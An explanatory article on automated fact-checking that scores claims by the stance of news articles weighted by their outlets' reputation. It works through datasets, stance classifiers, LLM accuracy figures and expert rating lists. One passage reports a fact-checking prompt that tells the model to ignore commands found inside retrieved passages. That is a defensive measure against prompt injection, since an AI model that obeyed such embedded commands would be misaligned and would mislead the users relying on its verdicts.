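# Checking claims automatically from news-source reputation and article stance: how it is done and where it fails

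## What the method is and what it assumes

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a statement of fact is true. The statement is the *claim*, and the label or probability that the software gives it is the *verdict*. Some systems compare the claim with an encyclopedia or a table of official figures. Others search the web for news articles that mention the claim, work out which side each article takes, and give some outlets more weight than others. These systems infer what happened from who reported it and how, without examining the event itself.

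An article's *stance* on a claim is support (+1), denial (−1), or neutral (0) if the article reports the claim without taking a side. An outlet's *source reputation* is a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how much to trust it. Experts assign this score, or a program learns it from the outlet's record. Dinkov, Koychev and Nakov (2019), in *Detecting Toxicity in News Articles*, rank stance and source reputation above writing style and timing as signals for checking a claim. A *combining rule* turns the stances of all the articles and the reputations of their outlets into one verdict.

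One reason to use such a shortcut is that professional fact-checking is slow. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) reports that a single check can take several hours or days, because the journalist has to find the sources, judge each one and compare them. There are also few fact-checkers. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide, down from a high of 464 in 2024. PolitiFact (2026), reporting on the same census, puts them in 116 countries, an average of fewer than four per country. Outlets' reputations can be rated in advance, so when a new claim appears, only the articles' stances remain to be determined.

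Readers can also follow the reasoning, because a verdict can be explained in terms such as "two outlets with good records deny this". In 2018 Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues built a system, described in *An Interpretable Joint Graphical Model for Fact-Checking from Crowds*, that bases its verdicts only on stance and reputation. They deliberately did not use the articles' wording as direct evidence of truth. One of the most predictive words was "journalist", and they saw no way to explain to a user why that word should make a claim more likely to be true.

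### The sum, with numbers

*Emergent*, a 2016 paper by Ferreira and Vlachos, presents a collection of rumours, including one that the singer Robert Plant ripped up an $800 million contract to reunite the band Led Zeppelin. The paper prints three articles about this rumour with a journalist's reading of each. The journalist marked the Mirror's article as supporting the claim, US News's as denying it, and Forbes's, which said Plant had "reportedly" torn up the contract, as neutral. The collection contains no reputation scores, so the ones below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

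| Outlet | Stance | Reputation (invented) | Reputation × stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | +1 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| US News | −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Forbes | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Sum | | | −0.4 |

The rule behind the last column is the simplest one in use:

score(claim) = sum over all articles of (reputation of the outlet × stance of the article)

A positive score suggests that the claim is true, a negative score suggests that it is false, and a score near zero leaves the matter undecided. Here the score is −0.4, which agrees with the journalist's verdict of "false", but the agreement proves nothing because the reputations are invented. Swapping the scores of the Mirror and US News would change the result to +0.4. With one article for the claim and one against, a plain count would have produced a tie, so the reputations alone decide this case. Weighting the articles by popularity instead would have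 favored the false claim, since readers had shared the Mirror's article 39,140 times and the denial 850 times.

The sum grows with the number of articles, so a score of −0.4 from three articles is a stronger signal than −0.4 from thirty. Dividing by the total reputation (here 1.9) gives −0.21 on a fixed scale from −1 to +1, but the designer still has to choose how far from zero is far enough to judge the claim. A score near zero is ambiguous, because it can mean that every article was neutral, that the search found only outlets with low reputations, or that highly reputable outlets contradicted one another.

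Nakov (2020), in *Can We Spot the "Fake News" Before It Was Even Written?*, gives essentially this formula and calls it an oversimplification. Nakov also explains that support from an unreliable article is a sign that the claim is *false*, which the formula cannot express. With reputations between 0 and 1, support from even the worst outlet adds nothing to the score. For that support to count against a claim, the outlet's reputation would have to be negative. On a scale from −1 to +1, the Mirror's 0.4 becomes −0.2 and US News's 0.8 becomes +0.6. The score then falls from −0.4 to −0.8, because the Mirror's support now counts against the rumour. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad outlets behave. A hoax site may also print correct football results, so it would be a mistake to treat everything it publishes as probably false.

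### What the sum takes for granted

The formula works only if reputable outlets tend to be right. Dinkov and colleagues state the usual assumption that reliable media agree with true claims and disagree with false ones, while unreliable media mostly do the opposite. This describes averages, but the system applies it to single articles. An outlet that earned its score on politics may publish a careless article about medicine. Outlets also change owners and staff. *Assessing the Credibility of Claims on the Web* (Popat, 2017), which outlines a doctoral project on such a system, lists as one of the system's limitations that the learned reputations stay fixed after training.

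The formula also needs a stance for every article and assumes that people can determine it from the text, which is only sometimes true. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a headline used to check the claim that the armed group ISIS was harvesting human organs to fund its operations. In the headline, an Iraqi official accuses ISIS of doing this. The journalist marked the headline as neutral because it only passes on an accusation, but all the paid online workers who labelled it marked it as support. Depending on which label is used, the article adds either nothing or the outlet's full reputation to the score.

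Adding up the articles also treats each one as separate evidence, as if its reporter had checked the claim independently. Suppose two small sites, each with a reputation of 0.4, copy the Mirror's story about Plant. The first copy raises the score from −0.4 to zero and the second raises it to +0.4, so the verdict changes from false to true without any new evidence about the contract. Such copying is plausible, and Ferreira and Vlachos motivate their work with news aggregators that republish stories from social media without checking them.

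Finally, the score runs from "false" to "true", which suits a claim that is entirely one or the other. A claim that is half true and half false may well be supported by some good outlets and denied by others, which gives it a score near zero, the same as a claim with no evidence. Even for clear-cut claims, some researchers find the words "true" and "false" too strong. Guo and colleagues note that "supported" and "refuted" are often preferable, because many systems never assess the evidence they rely on. *DeClarE* (2018), a paper on another system for checking claims against web articles, uses "credibility" instead of "truth" on the ground that objective truth is often elusive or ill-defined.

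### From databases to news articles

The idea of weighting sources by their record predates its use on news and comes from *truth discovery*, database research on resolving conflicts between sources that give different values for the same thing. In *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) open with a search for the height of Mount Everest that returned 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. A majority vote would have chosen the first figure, which appeared most often, but they take the third, from Wikipedia, as correct.

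A vote that gives more weight to reliable sources would do better, but usually nobody knows in advance which sources are reliable. Truth discovery gets around this without needing people to supply any correct answers. It uses a circular definition in which a source is reliable if it often gives true values, and a value is true if reliable sources give it. The program starts with a guess at each source's weight and picks the answer with the most total weight for each question. It then raises the weight of the sources that gave the winning answers, lowers the others, and repeats both steps until little changes.

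The survey illustrates the gain with three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians. For Barack Obama, two sources say Kenya and one says Hawaii. A majority vote picks Kenya, but truth discovery picks Hawaii because the source that gives it has the better record on the other five politicians. In a weighted vote, this happens only if that source outweighs the other two combined, so a slightly better record is not enough. In the news version of the method, a single trusted outlet can likewise outweigh several doubtful ones, so a wrong rating can lead to a wrong verdict.

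When sources fill in the same database field, a program can detect that "Hawaii" conflicts with "Kenya" without interpreting either word. Ordinary claims have no such field. *Credibility Assessment of Textual Claims on the Web* (Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a story that a 15-year-old was killed while trespassing during a game of Pokémon Go. There are no rival values to compare, only articles that treat the story in different ways. The system in the paper searched Google for any such claim and judged the articles it found by their writing style and source. It did not determine each article's stance, and this caused errors because respectable outlets often mentioned a false claim in order to report that somebody had denied it.

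A year later, the same group added an estimate of each article's stance in *Where the Truth Lies* (Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017). They also used stance to learn reputations, giving an outlet credit whenever it had supported a true claim or denied a false one. This avoids the circularity of truth discovery because the true and false labels come from professional fact-checkers, but it means the system can learn only from claims that humans have already checked. Later researchers trained more elaborate models to combine these signals. More recently, large language models with access to a search engine find the articles, read them and judge the claim in a single process, often without an explicit formula.

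### The two datasets behind the early systems

Much of the early evidence for the method comes from two collections of claims, and the mix of claims in each affects how to interpret a good result.

| | Emergent | Snopes set |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 300 | 4,856 |
| True | 21% | 26.3% |
| False | 37% | 73.7% |
| Unknown | 42% | none |
| Articles | 2,595, each with a one-line headline | 133,272 web pages |
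| Average per claim | 8.65 | 27.44 |
| Stance labels | by journalists | none |

Emergent grew out of a rumour-debunking project that the journalist Craig Silverman ran with the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Journalists identified rumours, searched for articles that mentioned them, summarised each article in a headline and marked its stance. Of the headlines, 47.7% support their claim, 15.2% deny it and 37.1% are neutral. Support outnumbers denial by about three to one even though the collection has more false claims than true ones, so simply counting articles could mislead. The imbalance also suggests that much of the press repeats rumours and that few outlets later deny them.

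Every claim in Emergent began as unverified, and the journalist changed the label to true or false after finding adequate evidence in the collected articles. A system that predicts the verdict from those articles is therefore partly predicting how the journalist read them, and high agreement between the two would not show that both were right. The label is still "unknown" for 42% of the claims (about 126 of 300), and the simple sum can represent that outcome only as a score near zero.

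The Snopes set is larger and cruder. Popat and colleagues took the claims that the fact-checking website Snopes had published up to February 2016, searched Google for each one, and kept up to 30 results per claim, excluding Snopes's own pages. Nobody labelled the stance of these pages. In 2017, Popat and colleagues ran their stance program on them and found a passage for or against the claim in 80,421 of the 133,272 pages. Those 80,421 pages came from 23,260 sources, an average of about three and a half per source, which is little evidence for learning a source's reputation.

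Snopes exists largely to debunk hoaxes, which is why 73.7% of the claims in the set are false. A program that always answered "false" would be right 73.7% of the time, so the researchers also report macro-averaged accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on true claims and the accuracy on false ones. The same program would score 50% on this measure.

The claims split cleanly into true and false partly because Popat and colleagues simplified the labels. Snopes's editors also use labels in between. Popat and colleagues counted "mostly true" as true and "mostly false" as false, and they dropped claims rated partially true or partially false.

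## Finding articles and judging their stance

### What to search for

The simplest way to find articles about a claim is to paste the claim into a search engine, as Popat and colleagues did for the Snopes set. For a second test, they used hoaxes and fictitious people listed on Wikipedia. They had only names to start from, so they searched for each name followed by "exists" or "is genuine". Believers are more likely than debunkers to write those words, so these queries may skew the results towards articles that support the claim.

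A long claim can also make a poor query, because few pages contain all of its words. *FAKTA* (Nadeem, Fang and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that keeps only the claim's verbs, nouns, adjectives and names, which gives a query of five to ten words. If the search finds nothing, the system drops the last word and searches again, repeating this until it finds something. Each dropped word widens the search, so the articles may be about the same people but a different event.

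They measured the effect on FEVER, a collection of 145,000 claims matched to Wikipedia pages. With one search program, the full claim brought up a relevant page as the first result 43.1% of the time, and the shortened query only 40.7%. Reordering the results more than made up for the loss. The new ranking used this formula:

new score = (shared keywords ÷ keywords in the claim) × (shared keywords ÷ keywords in the title) × original score

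A keyword is "shared" if it appears in both the claim and the page's title. With this ranking, a relevant page came first 62.4% of the time. Google's results improved much less, from 56.6% to 57.8%. The formula would probably help less with news, because newspaper headlines often don't name their subject as plainly as Wikipedia titles do.

### How many results to keep

The Snopes set has up to 30 results per claim, whereas Nguyen and colleagues kept only the 10 on Google's first page. In the FEVER test, the first few results seemed to matter most. Google's first result was relevant for 56.6% of claims, while the first five included a relevant page for 71.9%, the first ten for 73.9% and the first twenty for 74.9%. But a system that adds up stances needs several articles rather than one good page, so it has more to gain from a longer list.

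There may be few articles about a new claim. Popat and colleagues took 439 claims whose date of origin they knew and searched Google day by day for the following month. They found about 6,000 relevant articles, or roughly 14 per claim over the whole month, so a system checking a claim in its first days may have only a handful to work with.

Nadeem and colleagues' system searches only Wikipedia and 2,500 news sites that the website Media Bias/Fact Check has rated: 1,300 as high in factual accuracy, 500 as mixed and 700 as low. Every news article it finds therefore comes with a rating of its source. But the system can't use a local paper or specialist site that isn't on the list, even if that is the only outlet that investigated the claim.

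Many search results share words with the claim without being about it. For *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset*, Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022) therefore had annotators first decide whether an article stated the claim, suggested it, or did not contain it. An article full of anecdotes about failed flu vaccines, for example, can suggest that the vaccine does not work without saying so. The annotators judged stance only if the claim was stated or suggested. Their "neutral" label covers both articles that take no side and articles that give arguments for both sides. Both kinds count as zero in the simple sum, although the second may contain much evidence.

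Systems that use language models still need this filter. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compares several systems on different collections of claims and finds that language models too often answer "not enough information" on informal or scientific claims, for which the search tends to return loosely related text.

### Whether to keep fact-checkers' own pages

Popat and colleagues left out Snopes's own pages because a program could copy the correct answer from them. The debunking site thatsfake.com remained, however, and was among the sources their system learned to treat as most reliable. Some of the system's correct verdicts may therefore rest on another fact-checker's work, and its accuracy could be lower on claims nobody has checked yet.

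Outside experiments, a claim-checking tool has no reason to ignore existing fact-checks. Srba and colleagues point out that many misleading medical articles repeat claims that experts have already checked. Their dataset contains about 3,500 such claims and 317,000 articles and blog posts, so that programs can learn to match the two. A practical tool should search for an existing fact-check first and use stance and reputation only when it finds none.

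### From article to stance

A news article may spend ten paragraphs on background and two sentences on the claim. Popat and colleagues' algorithm looks for those sentences as follows:

1. Cut the article into every possible snippet of one to four consecutive sentences.
2. Measure how much of the claim's wording each snippet repeats, counting single words and pairs of neighbouring words.
3. Drop every snippet with an overlap below 40%. If none remains, ignore the article.
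4. Use a classifier to estimate the probability that each remaining snippet supports the claim and the probability that it denies it.
5. Multiply the larger of the two probabilities by the overlap, and keep the five snippets with the highest results.
6. Average the five support probabilities, and separately the five denial probabilities. These two averages are the article's stance.

One of their examples is the claim "The use of solar panels drains the sun of energy". It contains eight different words and nine different pairs of adjacent words, 17 items in all. The system selected a four-sentence denial that compares solar panels with wind farms and fossil fuels. This passage repeats six of the words and three of the pairs ("solar panels", "the sun" and "of energy"). If each item counts once, the overlap is 9 out of 17, or 53%, and the passage is kept at step 3. The sentence about wind farms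 shares only the word "of" with the claim, so on its own it would score 6% and be discarded.

Popat and colleagues chose the 40% threshold by trying values from 20% to 80% on separate data. Any such threshold favours text that repeats the claim's wording. The algorithm would discard an article that says photovoltaic modules take nothing from their light source, even though it denies the claim just as firmly.

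In step 1, an article of 20 sentences yields 74 overlapping snippets, and a single sentence can appear in as many as ten of them. The five best snippets may therefore be versions of the same passage. If that passage repeats a rumour's wording and the denial comes later in different words, the method can classify the article as supporting the rumour.

The classifier in step 4 is a logistic regression, a model that gives each word or word pair a weight and turns the total into a probability. It learned from articles on fact-checking sites, using those that confirmed a claim as examples of support and those that debunked one as examples of denial. The strongest signs of denial made sense, such as "hoax", "satirical" and "not true". The signs of support included "marital", "honor" and "coverage", which seem to reflect the topics of the true stories that happened to be in the collection. The classifier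 had apparently learned the words debunkers use and treated articles without them as supportive.

The stance classifier built by Popat and colleagues was 76.69% accurate. Always answering "deny" would have scored about 74%, because Snopes mostly debunks claims. The small margin does not mean that the classifier learned nothing, since its training gave more weight to mistakes on supporting articles, which gives up some overall accuracy to treat the two sides more evenly. But the test used text written by fact-checkers, who usually state their position plainly. Ordinary news reports are harder to classify, and many are neutral, a label this classifier does not have.

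### Reading only the headline

Some systems judge an article's stance from its headline alone, because headlines are short, free to read and usually about the main point. *Believe it or not*, another 2018 paper, by Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues, describes a fact-checking website whose stance classifier compares the claim with each article's headline, using shared words, grammar and paraphrases. Trained on Emergent, the classifier was right about 70% of the time, compared with 47.7% for always answering "support". Its margin over that baseline was much larger than the snippet classifier's margin over its own, but the two accuracies are not directly comparable because one test had three labels and the other had two.

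*Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of 2,000 Korean analysis and opinion articles on 47 public issues, such as a ban on dog meat. Annotators labelled the stance of each article as a whole, and separately labelled its headline, opening paragraph, closing paragraph and quotations. They labelled 49.6% of the headlines neutral, but only 33.7% of the articles. A system that reads only the headline would therefore record many articles as neutral when they take a side.

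Lee and colleagues then gave a language model the full article together with predicted stance labels for its parts. Removing the label for the opening paragraph lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 61.0%, while removing the label for the headline lowered it only to 67.2%. If a system can read only one paragraph beyond the headline, the first is the obvious choice. Quotations were a poor guide to an article's stance, since journalists routinely quote people they disagree with. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between the stance of the quotations and that of the whole article was about 0.3, compared with about 0.7 for the headline and the opening and closing paragraphs.

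### Errors that come in clusters

Nguyen and colleagues tried their website on five claims picked at random from Emergent's test set. One was the false claim that the golfer Tiger Woods was serving a suspension after failing a drug test. Many of the articles denied it, but the classifier got the stance of 8 out of 10 wrong, marking denials as support. This was probably because the training data contained many articles supporting a different claim about Woods, from which the classifier had learned to treat the words "Tiger Woods" as a sign of support.

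Popat and colleagues had guarded against this kind of mistake by leaving names out of their classifier's vocabulary, since names such as "Obama" and "Trump" often turn up in hoaxes. This is easy to do, but any other word that happened to go with one stance in the training data can still mislead the classifier in the same way.

The results for all five claims show how little the average reveals:

| Claim | Journalists' verdict | Articles given the wrong stance |
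|---|---|---|
| Tiger Woods is suspended after failing a drug test | False | 80% |
| There is a case of Ebola in Kansas City | False | 90% |
| The officer leading the Charlie Hebdo investigation committed suicide | False | 30% |
| A 5-year-old was invoiced for missing a birthday party | True | 0% |
| India's government fired an employee absent for 24 years | True | 0% |

If the classifier misjudges one article about a claim, it is likely to misjudge others, because articles about the same claim use the same names and phrases. If its mistakes were independent and it made them on 30% of articles, it would get eight or more out of ten wrong only about once in 600 claims. Combining many articles cancels scattered errors but not errors in the same direction. A verdict based on the Woods articles would therefore be wrong however good the reputation scores were. Readers in Nguyen and colleagues'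 experiments tended to follow the system's mistakes.

All the errors in the table are on false claims. Five claims are too few to establish a rule, but a classifier that predicts "support" too often, because it is the most common label in its training data, would produce this pattern. It would do well on true claims, since most articles support them, but badly on the false claims that a fact-checker most needs to catch.

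### When people disagree about the stance

Whether a stance label is a mistake sometimes depends on whose label counts as correct. The journalist and the paid workers disagreed about the headline "Iraqi Official Accuses ISIS Of Harvesting Organs To Finance Operations". The journalist labeled it "neutral" based on what the outlet itself asserted, while the workers labeled it "support", apparently based on which way the headline would push a reader. Either criterion is reasonable, but a system has to settle on one because labels based on different criteria cannot be mixed.

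Nguyen and colleagues collected five labels from paid workers for every headline in Emergent and found the task "often difficult and somewhat subjective". The labels improved when workers had to copy out the words in the headline that justified their choice. Emergent has only one journalist's label per article, so the collection doesn't show how often a second journalist would have agreed. Without that, nobody knows how close to 100% a perfect classifier would come.

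In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of news coverage of a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, two people labelled the stance of 153 items and disagreed on 67 of them. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A third person settled the disagreements by applying the written rules strictly. A language model then matched the settled labels 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. The model evidently followed the rules well, but its high score depends on one person's reading of the hard cases.

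### How well current models do

In a current system, a language model may not need special training to judge stance and can work from instructions alone. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs the model to mark each retrieved passage as supporting, partly supporting, refuting or irrelevant, and states that relevance is not evidence of truth. It also instructs the model to ignore any commands inside the passages. Older classifiers did not need this precaution because they could not follow commands.

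Small trained models remain competitive. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes one with 355 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that sorts documents into pro, con and neutral on topics absent from its training data. For short texts, *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tests a language model's labels on Reddit discussions of the Israel-Gaza war against those of one trained annotator. The recent results differ widely:

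| Study | What the system judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Long Korean articles on public issues | 66.1% accuracy; 67.8% with labels for the parts |
| *Whose Side Are You On?* | Reddit discussions of a war | 87% accuracy |
| *Factual Yet One-Sided* | Retrieved documents on contested questions | 0.889 macro-F1 |
| *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* | News about a disease outbreak | 93% accuracy |

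Macro-F1 is the average of each label's F1 score, which is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1. The studies used different texts and labels, so the table is not a ranking. A fact-checker has to decide whether a news report supports or denies a statement of fact, and none of the four tests matches that task exactly. For example, the outbreak study's categories include blame and reassurance.

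Lee and colleagues' figure is low partly because they tested models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, that newer ones have long overtaken. Long articles that argue by selection and emphasis are also difficult to classify. Without help, the best model recognised fewer than half of the 323 supportive articles, marking 128 as neutral and 48 as opposed. The system failed to recognise support in one article that simply listed the benefits of a proposal to cut the number of seats in parliament. Accuracy was higher on opinion pieces (78%) than on analysis (66.7%), and the collection leaves out straight news reports, whose writers avoid taking sides even more carefully.

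Some stance errors distort a claim's score more than others. In the simple sum, mistaking denial for neutral removes the article's weight from the score, while mistaking it for support shifts the score by twice that weight in the wrong direction. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, the small model had an F1 of 0.973 on neutral documents, and most of its mistakes confused pro with con.

### "Officials say"

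Language models still have trouble telling who is making a claim in a news article. In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) asked models to identify what each source in a news sentence presents as true, and with what degree of commitment. In "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", the journalist asserts only that the company said this, while the company asserts that it is phasing out the routers. The best F1 score was 78.9% for the journalist's own commitments and 25.3% for those of the people and companies quoted. The second score exaggerates the difficulty for stance detection, because an answer counted only if the model got the source, the event and the degree of commitment all right. Of the 326 errors that Murzaku and Rambow sorted by type, 53 concerned the degree of commitment itself.

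*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several models could tell if a sentence asserted a statement embedded in it, as in "Jordan heard Bob was looking for her". The models were right about 65% of the time, though those in the main experiments date from 2024. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of language models answering questions about documents, describes "attribution drift", in which a model restates someone's opinion as fact. A fact-checker that did this would make the same choice as the paid workers did with the ISIS headline.

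Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested much newer models. Each model read a short description of an everyday scene and estimated the probability of a statement about it. In separate runs, it also received an extra sentence, introduced either as something "you learned" or with the words "Someone said that". The table shows how much the extra sentence changed the estimate on average, in percentage points.

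| Model | Opposing, learned | Opposing, "someone said" | Supporting, learned | Supporting, "someone said" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −24.7 | −16.5 | +25.9 | +23.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | −28.7 | −23.5 | +27.9 | +24.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −18.6 | −13.9 | +25.4 | +24.0 |

Anonymous hearsay in favour of a statement kept about 90% of its force or more, while hearsay against it lost between a fifth and a third. If the same thing happens with news, an unnamed source who spreads a rumour would count for nearly as much as an established fact, and one who denies it would count for noticeably less. It is far from certain that this applies to news, because the scenes were not news and Jhang noticed the difference between supporting and opposing hearsay only after seeing the results. One open model in the study, gpt-oss-120b, did not show it. There is also no agreed figure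 for how much a reader should discount hearsay.

### Headlines that differ from the article

Rewording a headline can change a current model's judgment even when the facts stay the same. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) wrote several headlines for each of 60 events, half real and half invented, and had four Chinese models rate each event's severity on a five-point scale. Emotional wording combined with an approximate number raised ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points over a plain headline, and positive rewording lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52.

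A system that judges stance from headlines is exposed to the same influence, even though stance is different from severity, and the exposure varies by subject. In a survey of 63,926 Chinese headlines, Zhou and Zhang put 25.2% of those about health in their two most manipulative categories, compared with 7.3% of those about finance. Giving the models the article along with the headline reduced the distortion in severity by 54% to 80%, depending on the model.

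## Rating the reputation of a news source

An outlet's reputation score can come from expert reviews, its popularity, its record on claims that fact-checkers have already settled, features of its website, or a language model. Experts look most closely at what an outlet does, but they can review only a limited number of outlets, so researchers keep looking for substitutes.

### Expert lists

Two organisations supply many of the ratings that researchers use. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) is an American website whose volunteers write a report on each outlet and grade its accuracy, political leaning and credibility. NewsGuard is a company whose journalists and editors score each site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria. According to *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024), a site earns 22 points if it does not repeatedly publish false content, 18 for gathering and presenting information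 responsibly, and 12.5 each for correcting errors and for distinguishing news from opinion. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (Heuer and Glassman, 2024) lists the other criteria, which are whether the site avoids deceptive headlines, discloses its ownership and financing, labels advertising, names its writers, and says who is in charge.

Researchers often count a site as unreliable if it scores below 60. A site that repeatedly published false content but met every other criterion would score 78 under this system, so it would count as reliable. Such sites are probably rare, but the example shows that most of the score rewards good practice. Good practice makes false reports less likely, but it doesn't show that any particular report is true.

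Expert ratings are useful because a person has examined the outlet, and MBFC also publishes its reasons, but many sites have no rating. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) looked at about 6.2 million posts containing links on the social network Bluesky. NewsGuard had scored the linked site for 16% of the posts, and MBFC had rated the site's politics for 13.6%. Many of the other links presumably led to pages that were not news. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) reports a smaller test that is closer to the sources a fact-checking system has to handle. It took 40 sources from the first page of Google's results for disputed questions. MBFC had reports on 29 of them, and 9 of those reports were incomplete or lacked crucial information.

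### How far the lists agree

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six expert lists in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. Correlations between pairs of lists ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The table gives some of their examples, converted to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Ad Fontes Media is another rating company, the fact-checkers are a panel that rated 60 sites, and Iffy lists only unreliable sites.

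| Outlet | MBFC | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | Iffy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1 |
| USA Today | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Before It's News | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 |
| What Does It Mean | 0.11 | not rated | 0.00 | 1 |

The lists mostly agree on which outlets are better, but the same score can mean different things on different lists. The fact-checkers put 80% of their sites below 0.60, while Ad Fontes put only 29% of its sites there. Part of the difference is that the fact-checkers rated mostly poor sites. But that can't explain why Common Dreams gets 0.75 from MBFC and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. In the simple sum, its support for a claim would count almost as much as the New York Times's under MBFC's ratings and almost nothing under the fact-checkers'.

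Even studies that use the same list set different cutoffs. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* counts every site below 60 on NewsGuard as unreliable, whereas the Bluesky study applies "low-credibility" only to sites at 30 or lower. Anyone who mixes lists also has to check whether a high score is good or bad, because on MBFC's ten-point scale a high score means poor factual reporting.

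Lin and colleagues merged the lists into one score for each of 11,520 sites, estimating missing ratings statistically. Common Dreams scores 0.54. Merging reduces the influence of any one list's peculiarities but, as they point out, cannot remove a bias that all the lists share.

### Popularity

Popularity figures are available for far more sites than experts could review. Before they learned reputations from stance, Popat and colleagues used two such figures, PageRank and a ranking by web traffic, as a stand-in for reputation. PageRank is Google's measure of how many pages link to a site and how important those pages are. The researchers gave up this approach because they found that The Onion, a satirical site that invents its stories, had a PageRank of 7 out of 10. People link to The Onion because it is funny, but PageRank counts those links the same way as links from people who trust a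 site. A system using PageRank would give a satirical story more weight than an accurate report in a small local paper.

Traffic rank alone predicted a site's factuality grade no better than always answering "high" in *Predicting Factuality of Reporting and Bias of News Media Sources* (Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2018). The paper used Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) grades for 1,066 sites. A program that used only traffic rank was right for 50.75% of them, and always answering "high" was right for 50.84%.

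### A rating learned from the outlet's record

Popat and colleagues replaced popularity with this formula:

reputation = (articles that support true claims + articles that deny false claims) ÷ all the outlet's articles in the data

Suppose one outlet has 4 articles in the data and another has 200, and each took the right side in three-quarters of them, so both score 0.75. If the stance classifier had misread one article, correcting the error would change the first outlet's score to 0.5 or 1, but the second's only to 0.745 or 0.755. An outlet that chose sides by coin toss would get at least 3 out of 4 right 31% of the time, but would almost never get 150 out of 200. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of long-run accuracies that fit the record, is 0.30 to 0.95 for the first outlet and 0.69 to 0.80 for the second.

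The first outlet could therefore be excellent or poor, yet the formula gives its articles the same weight as the second's. The first outlet is also the more typical case, since the Snopes set averages only three and a half usable pages per source.

The formula divides by zero for an outlet with no articles, so the system needs a default score, and the obvious choice is the midpoint, 0.5. One standard correction handles both short and empty records by adding a few imaginary articles to every outlet's record, say two right and two wrong. An unknown outlet then starts at 2/4, or 0.5, and its score moves away from that default only as evidence accumulates. The outlet with 4 articles gets 5/8, or about 0.63, and the one with 200 gets 152/204, or about 0.75.

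But a default of 0.5 is a substantial weight. In the simple sum, two unknown sites together outweigh an outlet rated 0.8. An outlet that took the wrong side in 100 out of 200 articles would also be rated 0.5, even though it has a record and an unknown site has none.

### Why learned ratings are circular

To apply the formula, a program must first determine the stance of every past article. The classifier that Popat and colleagues used was right about 77% of the time on text from fact-checking sites. If it were as accurate on news, and equally accurate on supporting and opposing articles, the scores would understate the difference between good and bad outlets. An outlet that was always right would score about 0.77, and one that was always wrong would score about 0.23.

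Stance errors do more damage when they consistently go in one direction. If the classifier tends to label a careful outlet's denials as support, the outlet loses reputation for denying false claims. When the outlet denies a new claim, the classifier is likely to mislabel that article too. The reputation score cannot correct this error because it was calculated from stance labels with the same error.

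Learned ratings also depend on which claims fact-checkers chose to examine. In the Snopes set, 73.7% of the claims are false, so without judging any claim on its merits, a site that denied every claim in a similar mix would score about 0.74, and a site that supported every claim would score about 0.26. Fact-checkers mostly pick doubtful stories that are already spreading, so the ratings are weak evidence of how reliable an outlet's routine reporting on courts or budgets is.

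The denominator also causes a problem in systems that recognise neutral articles. A news agency with six neutral articles and four on the right side would score 0.4, a poor rating for an outlet that never took the wrong side. Dividing by only the articles that take a side would raise its score to 1, but that score would be based on just four articles.

### Predicting the rating from features of the site

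A program can also learn what highly rated sites look like and use this to rate sites that no expert has rated. Baly and colleagues trained one on the style of each site's articles, its Wikipedia page, its Twitter account, its web address and its traffic. The program correctly predicted MBFC's grade (low, mixed or high) for 65.5% of sites, about 15 points better than always answering "high". With the articles alone, it was correct for 64.4%. Using only whether a site had a Wikipedia page, it was correct for 59.1%. This feature is useful and easy to check, but it penalises small or new outlets.

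More recent work gets much closer to the experts. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, describe a system that never sees the outlet's name. A language model, Llama 3.3, reads each article, compares it with Google results, and marks it as factual, mixed or misleading. It also looks for political bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. The system then gives recent articles more weight:

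weight = 1 ÷ (years between the article and the outlet's newest article + 1)

Finally, a decision tree assigns the outlet low, medium or high credibility through a short series of yes-or-no questions about the weighted totals. Its ratings matched MBFC's for 88.4% of 300 outlets, split equally among the three classes. Without the weighting by date, the figure was 83.4%.

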